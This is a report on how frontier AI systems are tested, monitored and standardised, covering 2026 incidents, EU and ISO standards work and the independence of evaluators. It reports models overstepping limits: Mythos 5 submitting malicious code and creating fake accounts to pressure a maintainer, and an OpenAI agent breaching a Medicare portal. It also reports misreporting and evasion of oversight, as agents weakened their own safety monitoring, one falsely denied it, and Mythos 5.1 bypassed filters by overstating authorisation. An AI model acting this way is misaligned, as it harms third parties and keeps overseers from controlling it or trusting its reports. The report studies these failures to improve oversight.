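A model that suspects a test when there isn't one can be at least as dangerous as one that misses a real test, as the UK institute found in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was then their standard practice, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In one attempt, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

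The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of the exercise by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included at least one. A small test could have detected this rate, about one run in five, if testers had counted such actions.

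*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why this had happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in models from other companies.

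They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to have thought everything was simulated. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 had wrongly thought so when its actions had real consequences. A developer that dismissed such results because "the model knew it was a test" would be relying on the model to recognise when it was not being tested. Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

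Anthropic has disclosed four other cases in which its models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests, all built by the same evaluation partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Because the models were misinformed, these cases are weaker evidence about the models' tendencies than the British case, but they are strong evidence about the testers' security.

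Anthropic took months to find all four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of what these incidents revealed.

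### What the tests had looked for

The exercises in these incidents were capability tests, which measured whether a model could complete a hacking task. A model that left the permitted area to get the answer might have scored as well as one that stayed inside. Before releasing Mythos 5 on 9 June, Anthropic had also tested for behaviour closer to what happened in the incidents, namely reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It found that the model sometimes took such actions, and reported this publicly. Testing had therefore found the general tendency seven weeks before the British incident, but the finding had not led anyone to switch off internet access in a hacking exercise. By September, Anthropic's card also covered attempts at hacking outside the scope of a task.

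OpenAI's incidents are harder to match to tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

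A propensity test could have caught this by giving the agent an ordinary task, placing a weakly protected copy of a government website where the agent would come across it, and counting how often the agent entered. The American benchmark of hacking skill, or any test like it, could show that an agent is able to enter a poorly protected portal, but not whether it would do so uninvited. A red team that tries to trick the agent would not be looking for uninvited entry either. The propensity test is practical, but its designers would have to think of the situation first, and an agent on the open internet meets far more situations than they can build.

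Other incidents happened before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research model that gained limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In October, it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

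A rule requiring testing before public release would not necessarily have applied in time in either case. Developers use new models for research and programming while release tests are still under way, often giving them access to valuable code and systems. OpenAI now requires a review when a model moves from research to staff use and another when it moves from staff to public use. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. The EU's duty can cover models that a company keeps in-house, as the section on the rules explained, but most other testing rules are tied to public release or an agency's first use.

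The number of incidents alone cannot show how well the tests worked. If a developer published 19 incidents and gave for each the model version, the setting (training, internal use or public use) and whether an earlier test had covered the behaviour, outsiders could separate the incidents that existing tests failed to catch from those that no test covered. The second group would be more useful to standards bodies, because each incident in it shows where a test is missing.

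### What changes after the test

Even a perfect test covers only one version of a system. Suppose the welfare agency's chatbot passes in March. In May the supplier switches to a newer model, in June the agency adds a Polish version, and in September it lets the chatbot submit claims. After that last change, a mistake about a lodger's rent could put a false statement on an official form rather than just produce a wrong answer. The March result provides no evidence about that risk, because the chatbot could not submit claims then.

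A model's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its tools. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 on the company's website, the safety instructions used there improved how the model handled harmful requests. An agency that builds a chatbot on such a model writes its own instructions, and would have to check whether they work as well.

Updates come quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. A newer version can be better overall but worse in ways that matter to a particular buyer. According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it was less honest under pressure and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

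The version that outsiders test may also differ from the one people get. METR (2026) based its observations of Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, on a snapshot called "Model 3 Early", almost seven weeks before the release. METR refers readers to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic that used much more internal information. Testing an early snapshot gives a developer time to act on the results, but readers need to know what changed afterwards. A short repeat test on the final version would show whether the early results still hold.

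### Evidence that only use can supply

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats oversight as three separate jobs: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating after an incident. Monitoring and investigation are useful even when tests are good, because some facts about a system do not exist until people use it, such as what they ask, what they believe and what they do with the answers.

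#### Staged release

A staged release gives a system to a few people first and widens access as evidence comes in. The welfare agency could begin with 200 claimants and have a caseworker check every answer before it is sent. The agency would see real questions while mistakes could still be corrected, and it could stop easily. It would also see how many claimants give up halfway, which a test with invented claimants cannot show.

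Anthropic stages access by type of user. Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5, with filters against misuse in biology and hacking, went to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models, with organisations applying to use the less restricted version. Staging access this way limits the harm if a safeguard or a judgement about the model is wrong, but it produces less evidence about misuse, because vetted partners who defend software are a poor sample of the people who would attack it.

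#### Monitoring

Monitoring can cover far more behaviour than a test. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's work inside the company and found cases in which the model got around safety filters or permission checks that were broken, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, a test of 1,000 outputs would probably miss the problem, but a monitor that read 50,000 outputs and recognised every case would have less than a 1% chance of missing it.

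If the monitor recognised only half the cases, it would still have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. But the agency would underestimate the rate by half unless it knew how often the monitor misses a case. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. It presents the monitor's counts as minimum estimates.

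A monitor can also prevent harm if it acts before the system does. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review when a system makes a mistake or attempts something unauthorised. The welfare agency, for example, might hold any claim in which the chatbot has entered an income the claimant never mentioned. If the agency only read conversations afterwards, it could still correct the claim, but perhaps not before the parent had missed a month's rent. Both approaches involve reading people's accounts of their money and families, so the agency needs limits on who sees them and for how long.

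Monitoring is becoming harder to rely on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's October cases add a simpler problem, which is that an agent that can change the monitoring settings may do so. An agency should at least keep those settings and the logs out of the system's reach.

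#### Incident reporting

An incident report lets organisations that might have the same problem learn from the one that reported it. On 28 July, the UK institute noticed data leaving its test system, and it published a report on 4 August. It no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests, and it has improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Any other tester who read the August report could make the same change to internet access within days.

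The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare incident for about three months. During that time the portal's operators could not check what the agent had seen or look for other intruders who had used the same weakness. Reporting deadlines such as New York's 72 hours would help with such delays if the duty covers the incident and requires telling the people affected as well as the regulator. Deadlines don't help until someone notices the incident, so they depend on good monitoring. Anthropic's fourth case went undetected for about seven months.

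#### Retesting

Monitoring shows only how the current version behaves with current users, so there is still reason to test again in case the next version behaves differently or attackers try something new. After the British incident, the researchers turned one alarming transcript into a repeatable experiment they could run on several models. The welfare agency could do the same on a small scale by adding every serious complaint to its test questions.

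No developer has to submit an updated model to the UK institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, says this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, even though the new version was better at hacking than the one involved in the July incident. An agency has more control over its own suppliers. Its contracts could require a fresh test after a serious incident or whenever a model, tool or language is added, and could allow the agency to keep the old version running until the new one passes.

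## Which bodies are expected to define the tests, and how far have they got?

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with "standardised protocols", but by early December 2026 no harmonised standard contained such protocols. The international committee's work on red-teaming is at an early stage. One European AI standard has gained legal force, but it covers how companies manage quality, and the rules it supports don't apply until December 2027.

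### How a standard gains legal force

A technical standard sets out an agreed way to make, measure or test something. Following one is usually voluntary, but in the EU doing so can have legal effect. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described this procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

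The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a standard. Experts draft it and try to reach consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text. National standards bodies then vote and comment on the draft in a public enquiry, which is normally followed by a formal vote. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

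The committee that writes a harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act has a lot of influence over what counts as "accurate enough". Suppose a European welfare agency buys a tool that decides who qualifies for housing benefit. The Act treats such a tool as high-risk, so its supplier must show, among other things, that it is accurate enough. If there is no harmonised standard, the supplier has to persuade the authorities that the questions it chose, say 500 of them, were a fair test. A supplier that can show it followed a harmonised standard doesn't have to defend its choice of method, and an authority that still has doubts has to explain what is wrong.

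Because of this effect, the EU's Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The Commission maintains that the ruling does not cover drafts or the minutes of the meetings that produce them. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, it can write its own "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to.

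None of this yet helps with the most powerful models, and the current European drafts contain no protocol for testing them. Article 55 of the AI Act lets their developers rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists, but following the Code does not bring the presumption of compliance that a standard would. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, covers only high-risk systems. The committee doing the work also paused new projects outside that request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

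The table lists the main documents. Only the first gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

| Document | Body | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Quality management by suppliers of high-risk systems | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, 18229, 18282 and 18283 | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Risk management; logging, transparency and human oversight; cybersecurity; bias | Drafts when last listed, in July 2026 |
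| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Red-teaming | Approved project, at the start of drafting when last listed |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Quality and safety of text systems that respond to prompts | Approved project with a working draft |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Security of AI models and systems | Published, but outside the AI Act request |
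| AI 800-2 | NIST | Automated benchmarks | Voluntary guidance, apparently still a draft |
| Best-practice guidance | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated evaluation of language models | Published; voluntary |

### Missed dates in Europe

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its standards for the AI Act were due in August 2025, but in April 2025 Euronews reported that the work would run into 2026. In slides for the Council of the EU, CEN and CENELEC explained that the standards were complex and unprecedented, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. CEN's entry for the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, shows that it reached public enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months after its due date.

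The Commission assessed whether the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, could meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It rejected the standard because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in what the management system was for. Following the standard therefore gives a company no presumption of compliance with EU law.

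In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved what they called exceptional measures to speed up the standards, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the national bodies supported a draft at the enquiry, it would skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

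Within days, the leaders of several of the standards projects asked to return to the usual consensus-driven process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they considered the use of handpicked experts a breach of the bodies' own rules and of the core principles of standardisation. According to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the drafts in question covered the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, their datasets and bias, where consensus was proving hardest to reach.

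The argument for speed was strong at the time. Companies were due to face legal duties in August 2026 with no agreed way to show that they had met them, and a standard is of little use to a supplier that has already designed its product. The Commission also needed the standards to enforce the law sensibly. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission told the committee's November meeting how urgent the "long-overdue standards" were. The shortened route still included the public enquiry, so national bodies and other interested groups could object.

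The argument for consensus is that it gives a standard authority, since legislators do not vote on the technical details. Hallensleben (2025), writing as JTC 21's chair in *Generative AI and international standardization*, says that standards draw their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake, though with limitations in practice. The shortened route can also delay corrections. If a statistician points out during the enquiry that a proposed bias test would miss discrimination against small groups, but the draft has enough support, the flawed test could gain legal force and remain uncorrected until the next version.

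The EU then postponed its high-risk rules. In November 2025, it began to consider a proposal to tie their start to the availability of standards, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but the final law sets fixed dates. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for other high-risk systems, mostly AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

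The postponement weakens the case for skipping votes. Companies still need the standards well before the rules apply, so the committee does not have 16 spare months. But a formal vote on the most disputed drafts, such as the one on bias, would now do much less harm than under the old deadline.

### What EN 18286 does for testing

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It explains how a supplier of high-risk AI should organise its governance, control its product from design to retirement, and document its work. The word "quality" in its title means compliance with legal requirements, as adamleonsmith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial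 Intelligence*, so it indicates less about how well a product works than a buyer might assume.

EN 18286 has so far changed rather little for testing, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything". The Act requires a supplier's quality management system to include procedures for testing before, during and after development. A supplier that follows EN 18286 should therefore have a testing plan and somebody responsible for it, which is worth having. But the supplier of the benefits tool could have excellent procedures and still use a poor set of test questions. The standard's presumption of conformity covers only the duty to have a quality management system.

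The standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias deal more directly with a tool's behaviour. In July, Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on quality and standards, listed all of them as still in development. None appears to have gained legal force since.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group had begun that March. It also defended industry's role, arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical one takes engineers who know the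 products, and that companies are the main users of the result.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts people rather than how much time they contribute. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting and draft text between them, while an academic may manage one meeting a month. "Independent" experts can include consultants, and the complaint asked for consultants to disclose their clients. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission admitted that it had no official statistics of its own.

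The complaint also omits facts that do not fit it well. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management. ANEC, the European consumer group for standards, has experts in every working group. EU grants pay for some of this work, averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade unions. But those grants cover work on all kinds of standards, and ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work.

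On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, concluding in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Publishing each expert's employer would take almost no effort and would let outsiders check both sides' claims. The Commission could address this in law, because it has proposed a replacement for the 2012 regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

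The issue will be more serious if a European committee ever takes up red-teaming of general-purpose models. A few developers know far more than anyone else about which attacks work on their models. The committee would need them to write a good standard, but they would then be helping to write the test that their own products have to pass.

### The international series on testing

The closest thing to a future standard for red-teaming is in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, is writing the series. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2 in November. It explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an established series of software-testing standards, to AI systems. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which broadly means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

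Part 7 covers red-teaming. ISO/IEC listed it on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, and the Serbian and German national bodies list no later stage. Its planned scope includes definitions, ways to identify risks and routes of attack, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. It is meant to be "technology-agnostic", so it should apply equally to a benefits chatbot and a system that reads X-rays. Because it is so broad, it probably won't specify in detail how to test either one.

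Part 8 is more specific, covering systems that take a written prompt and produce text, as most chatbots do. Singapore proposed it to standardise both benchmarking and red-teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft. Its scope includes how to analyse and interpret results, which is often the weakest part of published reports. But Part 8 is meant to build on the more general Part 7, so delays to Part 7 may also delay Part 8, which chatbot buyers need more.

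All of these are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still under development, and they are not binding by themselves. One of them could give a presumption of compliance in the EU only if CEN and CENELEC turned it into a European standard at the Commission's request and the Commission then cited it. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, so citation is not assured.

### Security testing from ETSI

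ETSI, the third recognised European body, comes from telecommunications. Its standard EN 304 223 sets out security requirements for AI models and systems. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, AI systems must undergo security testing before release, and operators are expected to test them again before deployment. The tests should cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information, and the standard encourages the use of independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in describing the requirements as firm.

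The second test would cover the parts that the welfare agency adds to its chatbot, such as the search tool. The standard would help much less if the chatbot misread the rule on lodgers, because that is an error, not a security breach. It also gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI.

### NIST and the International Network

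The US has no general equivalent of the European presumption. NIST's influence depends on whether other bodies adopt its voluntary guidance, which they sometimes do while it is still in draft. Its draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, became one of the main foundations for an international guide in July 2026.

That guide came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to measure AI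 well, which members can work on together without agreeing on how to regulate it.

NAAIMES wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, who assess models for governments and businesses, and added advice on elicitation to NIST's earlier draft. The guide covers only automated evaluations, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines as repeatable tests that score each item without direct human judgement. It leaves out red-teaming, AI agents and the interpretation of results.

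Those are large omissions, because an evaluator could use the guide to choose a benchmark for the agency's chatbot and run it properly, but not to decide whether a score of 90% was good enough. The guide also wouldn't help once the chatbot began to submit claims, because it would then be an agent. The members know about this gap, and UK AISI says they discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents at their July meeting in Seoul. They seem to have started with the part of testing that was easiest to agree on.

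Institutes from ten governments finished a document in under two years, partly because it creates no legal rights or duties. JTC 21's drafting is more contested because companies must be able to rely on its text against a regulator.

### What can be standardised when the attacks cannot

Red-teaming is hard to fit to the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. The checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests to be reproducible, so that anyone can verify the result objectively. But red-teamers adapt to each reply, so two good testers who attack the same chatbot will soon be asking it quite different things.

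A standard could avoid this by listing the attacks, but it would then have the weaknesses of any fixed test. The list would also become outdated because standards take so long to write. Part 7 alone has been in progress since April 2025. And no single list would suit both a benefits chatbot and a model that might help someone grow a virus.

Committees can still standardise much of the process around the attacks. A standard could start by requiring every team to set out its scope in writing before testing, including the harms it will not test. It could also define levels of access for testers, such as the public chat window, the chatbot's hidden instructions, and a copy with the filter switched off. "No failures at the third level" would then mean roughly the same thing in two suppliers' reports.

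Records are just as easy to specify. Testers could keep every conversation, including failed attempts, and note the hours spent and the number of tries at each goal, so that someone else could count the results again or repeat a successful attack. Competence is harder to specify, but CEN and CENELEC have set a precedent with a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. A standard for red teams might require each team to include someone who knows the field in which people will use the system and a fluent speaker of each language it supports.

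The Network's members have begun to work on how to report evaluation results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, argues that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. For a red-team exercise, that would include how the judges defined a failure, how often they disagreed, and what the developer changed afterwards.

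A more ambitious attempt is a draft guideline in Korean and English that hollobit has posted online. It divides an exercise into planning, design, execution, analysis, reporting and follow-up, with 83 activities in total. According to the draft, no existing standard covers the whole cycle. Such a long list could help a new team avoid missing steps, but it could also encourage a tired team to tick boxes without learning much. A regulator might not be able to tell from the completed list how useful the exercise had been.

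Even with such standards, the welfare agency could not use the red-team reports to rank its three suppliers' chatbots by safety, because the team that searched longest might have been less skilled. But it could give very little weight to a report based on four hours of testing through the chat window.

Another obstacle in the EU is that the Commission's checklist also says requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Rules on who the testers are and how long they work fit poorly with that. The Commission was still able to cite EN 18286, which is about how a company organises itself, because the Act itself requires suppliers to have a quality management system. Article 55 likewise requires developers to carry out and document adversarial testing, so a standard on how to run a red-team exercise might be acceptable on the same grounds,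 though the Commission would first have to ask for one.

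## Who runs the tests, and how far can their results be trusted?

The people with the most access to a model usually work for the company that sells it. Outside testers have less reason to want a good result, but they generally need the developer's permission to examine anything beyond the public product, and some also depend on its funding. Six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the agreement does not specify who counts as an auditor. The US government's testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its findings on models.

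### Four kinds of tester

Suppose the welfare agency is choosing a model for its chatbot and receives four reports on one candidate, from the developer, a firm the developer hired, a government institute and university researchers. All four testers report no serious flaws, but they probably reached that result in very different ways.

| Tester | Usual access | Who pays | Who decides what to publish | Main reason for caution |
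|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including versions without safeguards, internal activity, training records and logs of use | The developer | The developer | It gains from a good result and can leave out a bad one |
| Firm the developer pays | Whatever the contract grants, for as long as it lasts | The developer | Depends on the contract | The firm may want the next contract |
| Government institute | The public product; anything more by agreement, sometimes including versions with fewer safeguards | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer and its government's policy | Politics can change both access and publication |
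| Independent researchers | The public product, or the weights if the developer has released them | Grants, charities or the researchers themselves | The researchers | They often cannot tell which part of the system caused a result |

A developer can run tests that nobody else can. For example, only Anthropic could search its own transcripts for break-ins by its models. But a developer chooses which results to release, so its unfavorable results are more credible than its favorable ones. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, it had little to gain from exaggerating it.

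An outside firm may notice problems that the developer's staff no longer see, but the contract determines what the firm can examine and who reads its report. Suppose a supplier hires four firms, each with a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw, and shows the agency only the favorable reports. If the firms' mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one report misses the flaw. If the supplier has to show all four, the chance that every report misses it is under 3%. The agency should therefore ask how many tests the supplier commissioned as well as who carried them out.

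An audit can still be useful when the developer pays for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that listed companies pay their own financial auditors, but an independent board accredits those auditors under government oversight. The article complains that claims about AI safety rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. That fairly describes the paid firms but overlooks the government institutes. Outside testers can also be careless. The same outside partner built all four of the misconfigured hacking tests from which Anthropic's models reached real systems.

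Government institutes do not lose income if they report a serious flaw. The UK AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's biological safeguards after months of work with special access, so its conclusion is much stronger evidence than the same conclusion from a two-week contract. But OpenAI had to consent to that access, and non-profit evaluators such as METR also depend on invitations.

Independent researchers can publish their findings without anyone's permission, and others can usually repeat their tests. Independent researchers can also work quickly, as peralice did with Fable 5.2. But researchers with only public access can't switch off a filter, and the developer may update the product partway through a study.

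Public access to the finished chatbot is enough to answer the agency's main question, whether claimants get correct answers, because claimants will use the same chatbot. It is less useful for finding out whether a model could help someone grow a virus, because a test through the public chat window mostly measures the filter. The agency should therefore give most weight to the university's report on the first question and to the government institute's on the second, assuming both did competent work.

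A tester's outlook can matter as much as its income. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have faulted some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. These ties could affect which dangers a team looks for, but they are a poor reason to doubt an attack that the team recorded and others can repeat.

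Civil society groups also worry about which dangers get tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". If every accredited evaluator specialised in hacking and viruses, none would check whether a chatbot misreads the rule on lodgers and causes a parent to lose money.

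### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that asks each company for four layers of control. The company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to outside systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would also assess it. An independent board committee would receive reports from all three and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

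The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

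This order is awkward because the companies will hire auditors a month before they must have standards to audit against. An auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but would then be checking its own work. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the accord, they are to assess whether a company's controls work. Under the White House's December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor might check the controls on the benefits chatbot by confirming that the agency logs complaints and that somebody reads them, but monitoring its safety would require questioning the chatbot, attacking it or studying what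 it tells claimants. If the task is only to assess controls, a review of the company's paperwork could be enough.

Published accounts of the accord also mention no qualifications for auditors, no definition of independence, no minimum access and no level of risk at which a company fails. They mention no duty to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

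Professional auditors have asked for rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects the public and protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and established firms would probably benefit from strict entry rules. The auditors' concern is still reasonable, because a company that only has to hire somebody can meet the requirement with the cheapest and least demanding auditor.

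Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had proposed stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside a company, where they can examine its training, safeguards and incidents as well as its finished models. Under these conditions, frontier developers could not own or govern an evaluation organisation, be a significant customer for its other services, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Evaluators would have full editorial control and would disclose their methods, findings, access and terms.

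The condition on other business would exclude many obvious candidates, such as firms that already certify a developer's computer security and so have another contract to protect. The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report disagreements with each other or with company staff. Readers would learn more from knowing that two evaluators disagreed about a biological risk than from seeing only an agreed summary.

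Company leaders called for embedded evaluators before the letter appeared, but a company that invites outsiders in can still control what they see. For this reason, Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

The task force may still fill some of these gaps. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February, after every deadline the companies have accepted.

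### Government testers and their governments

The American centre that found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

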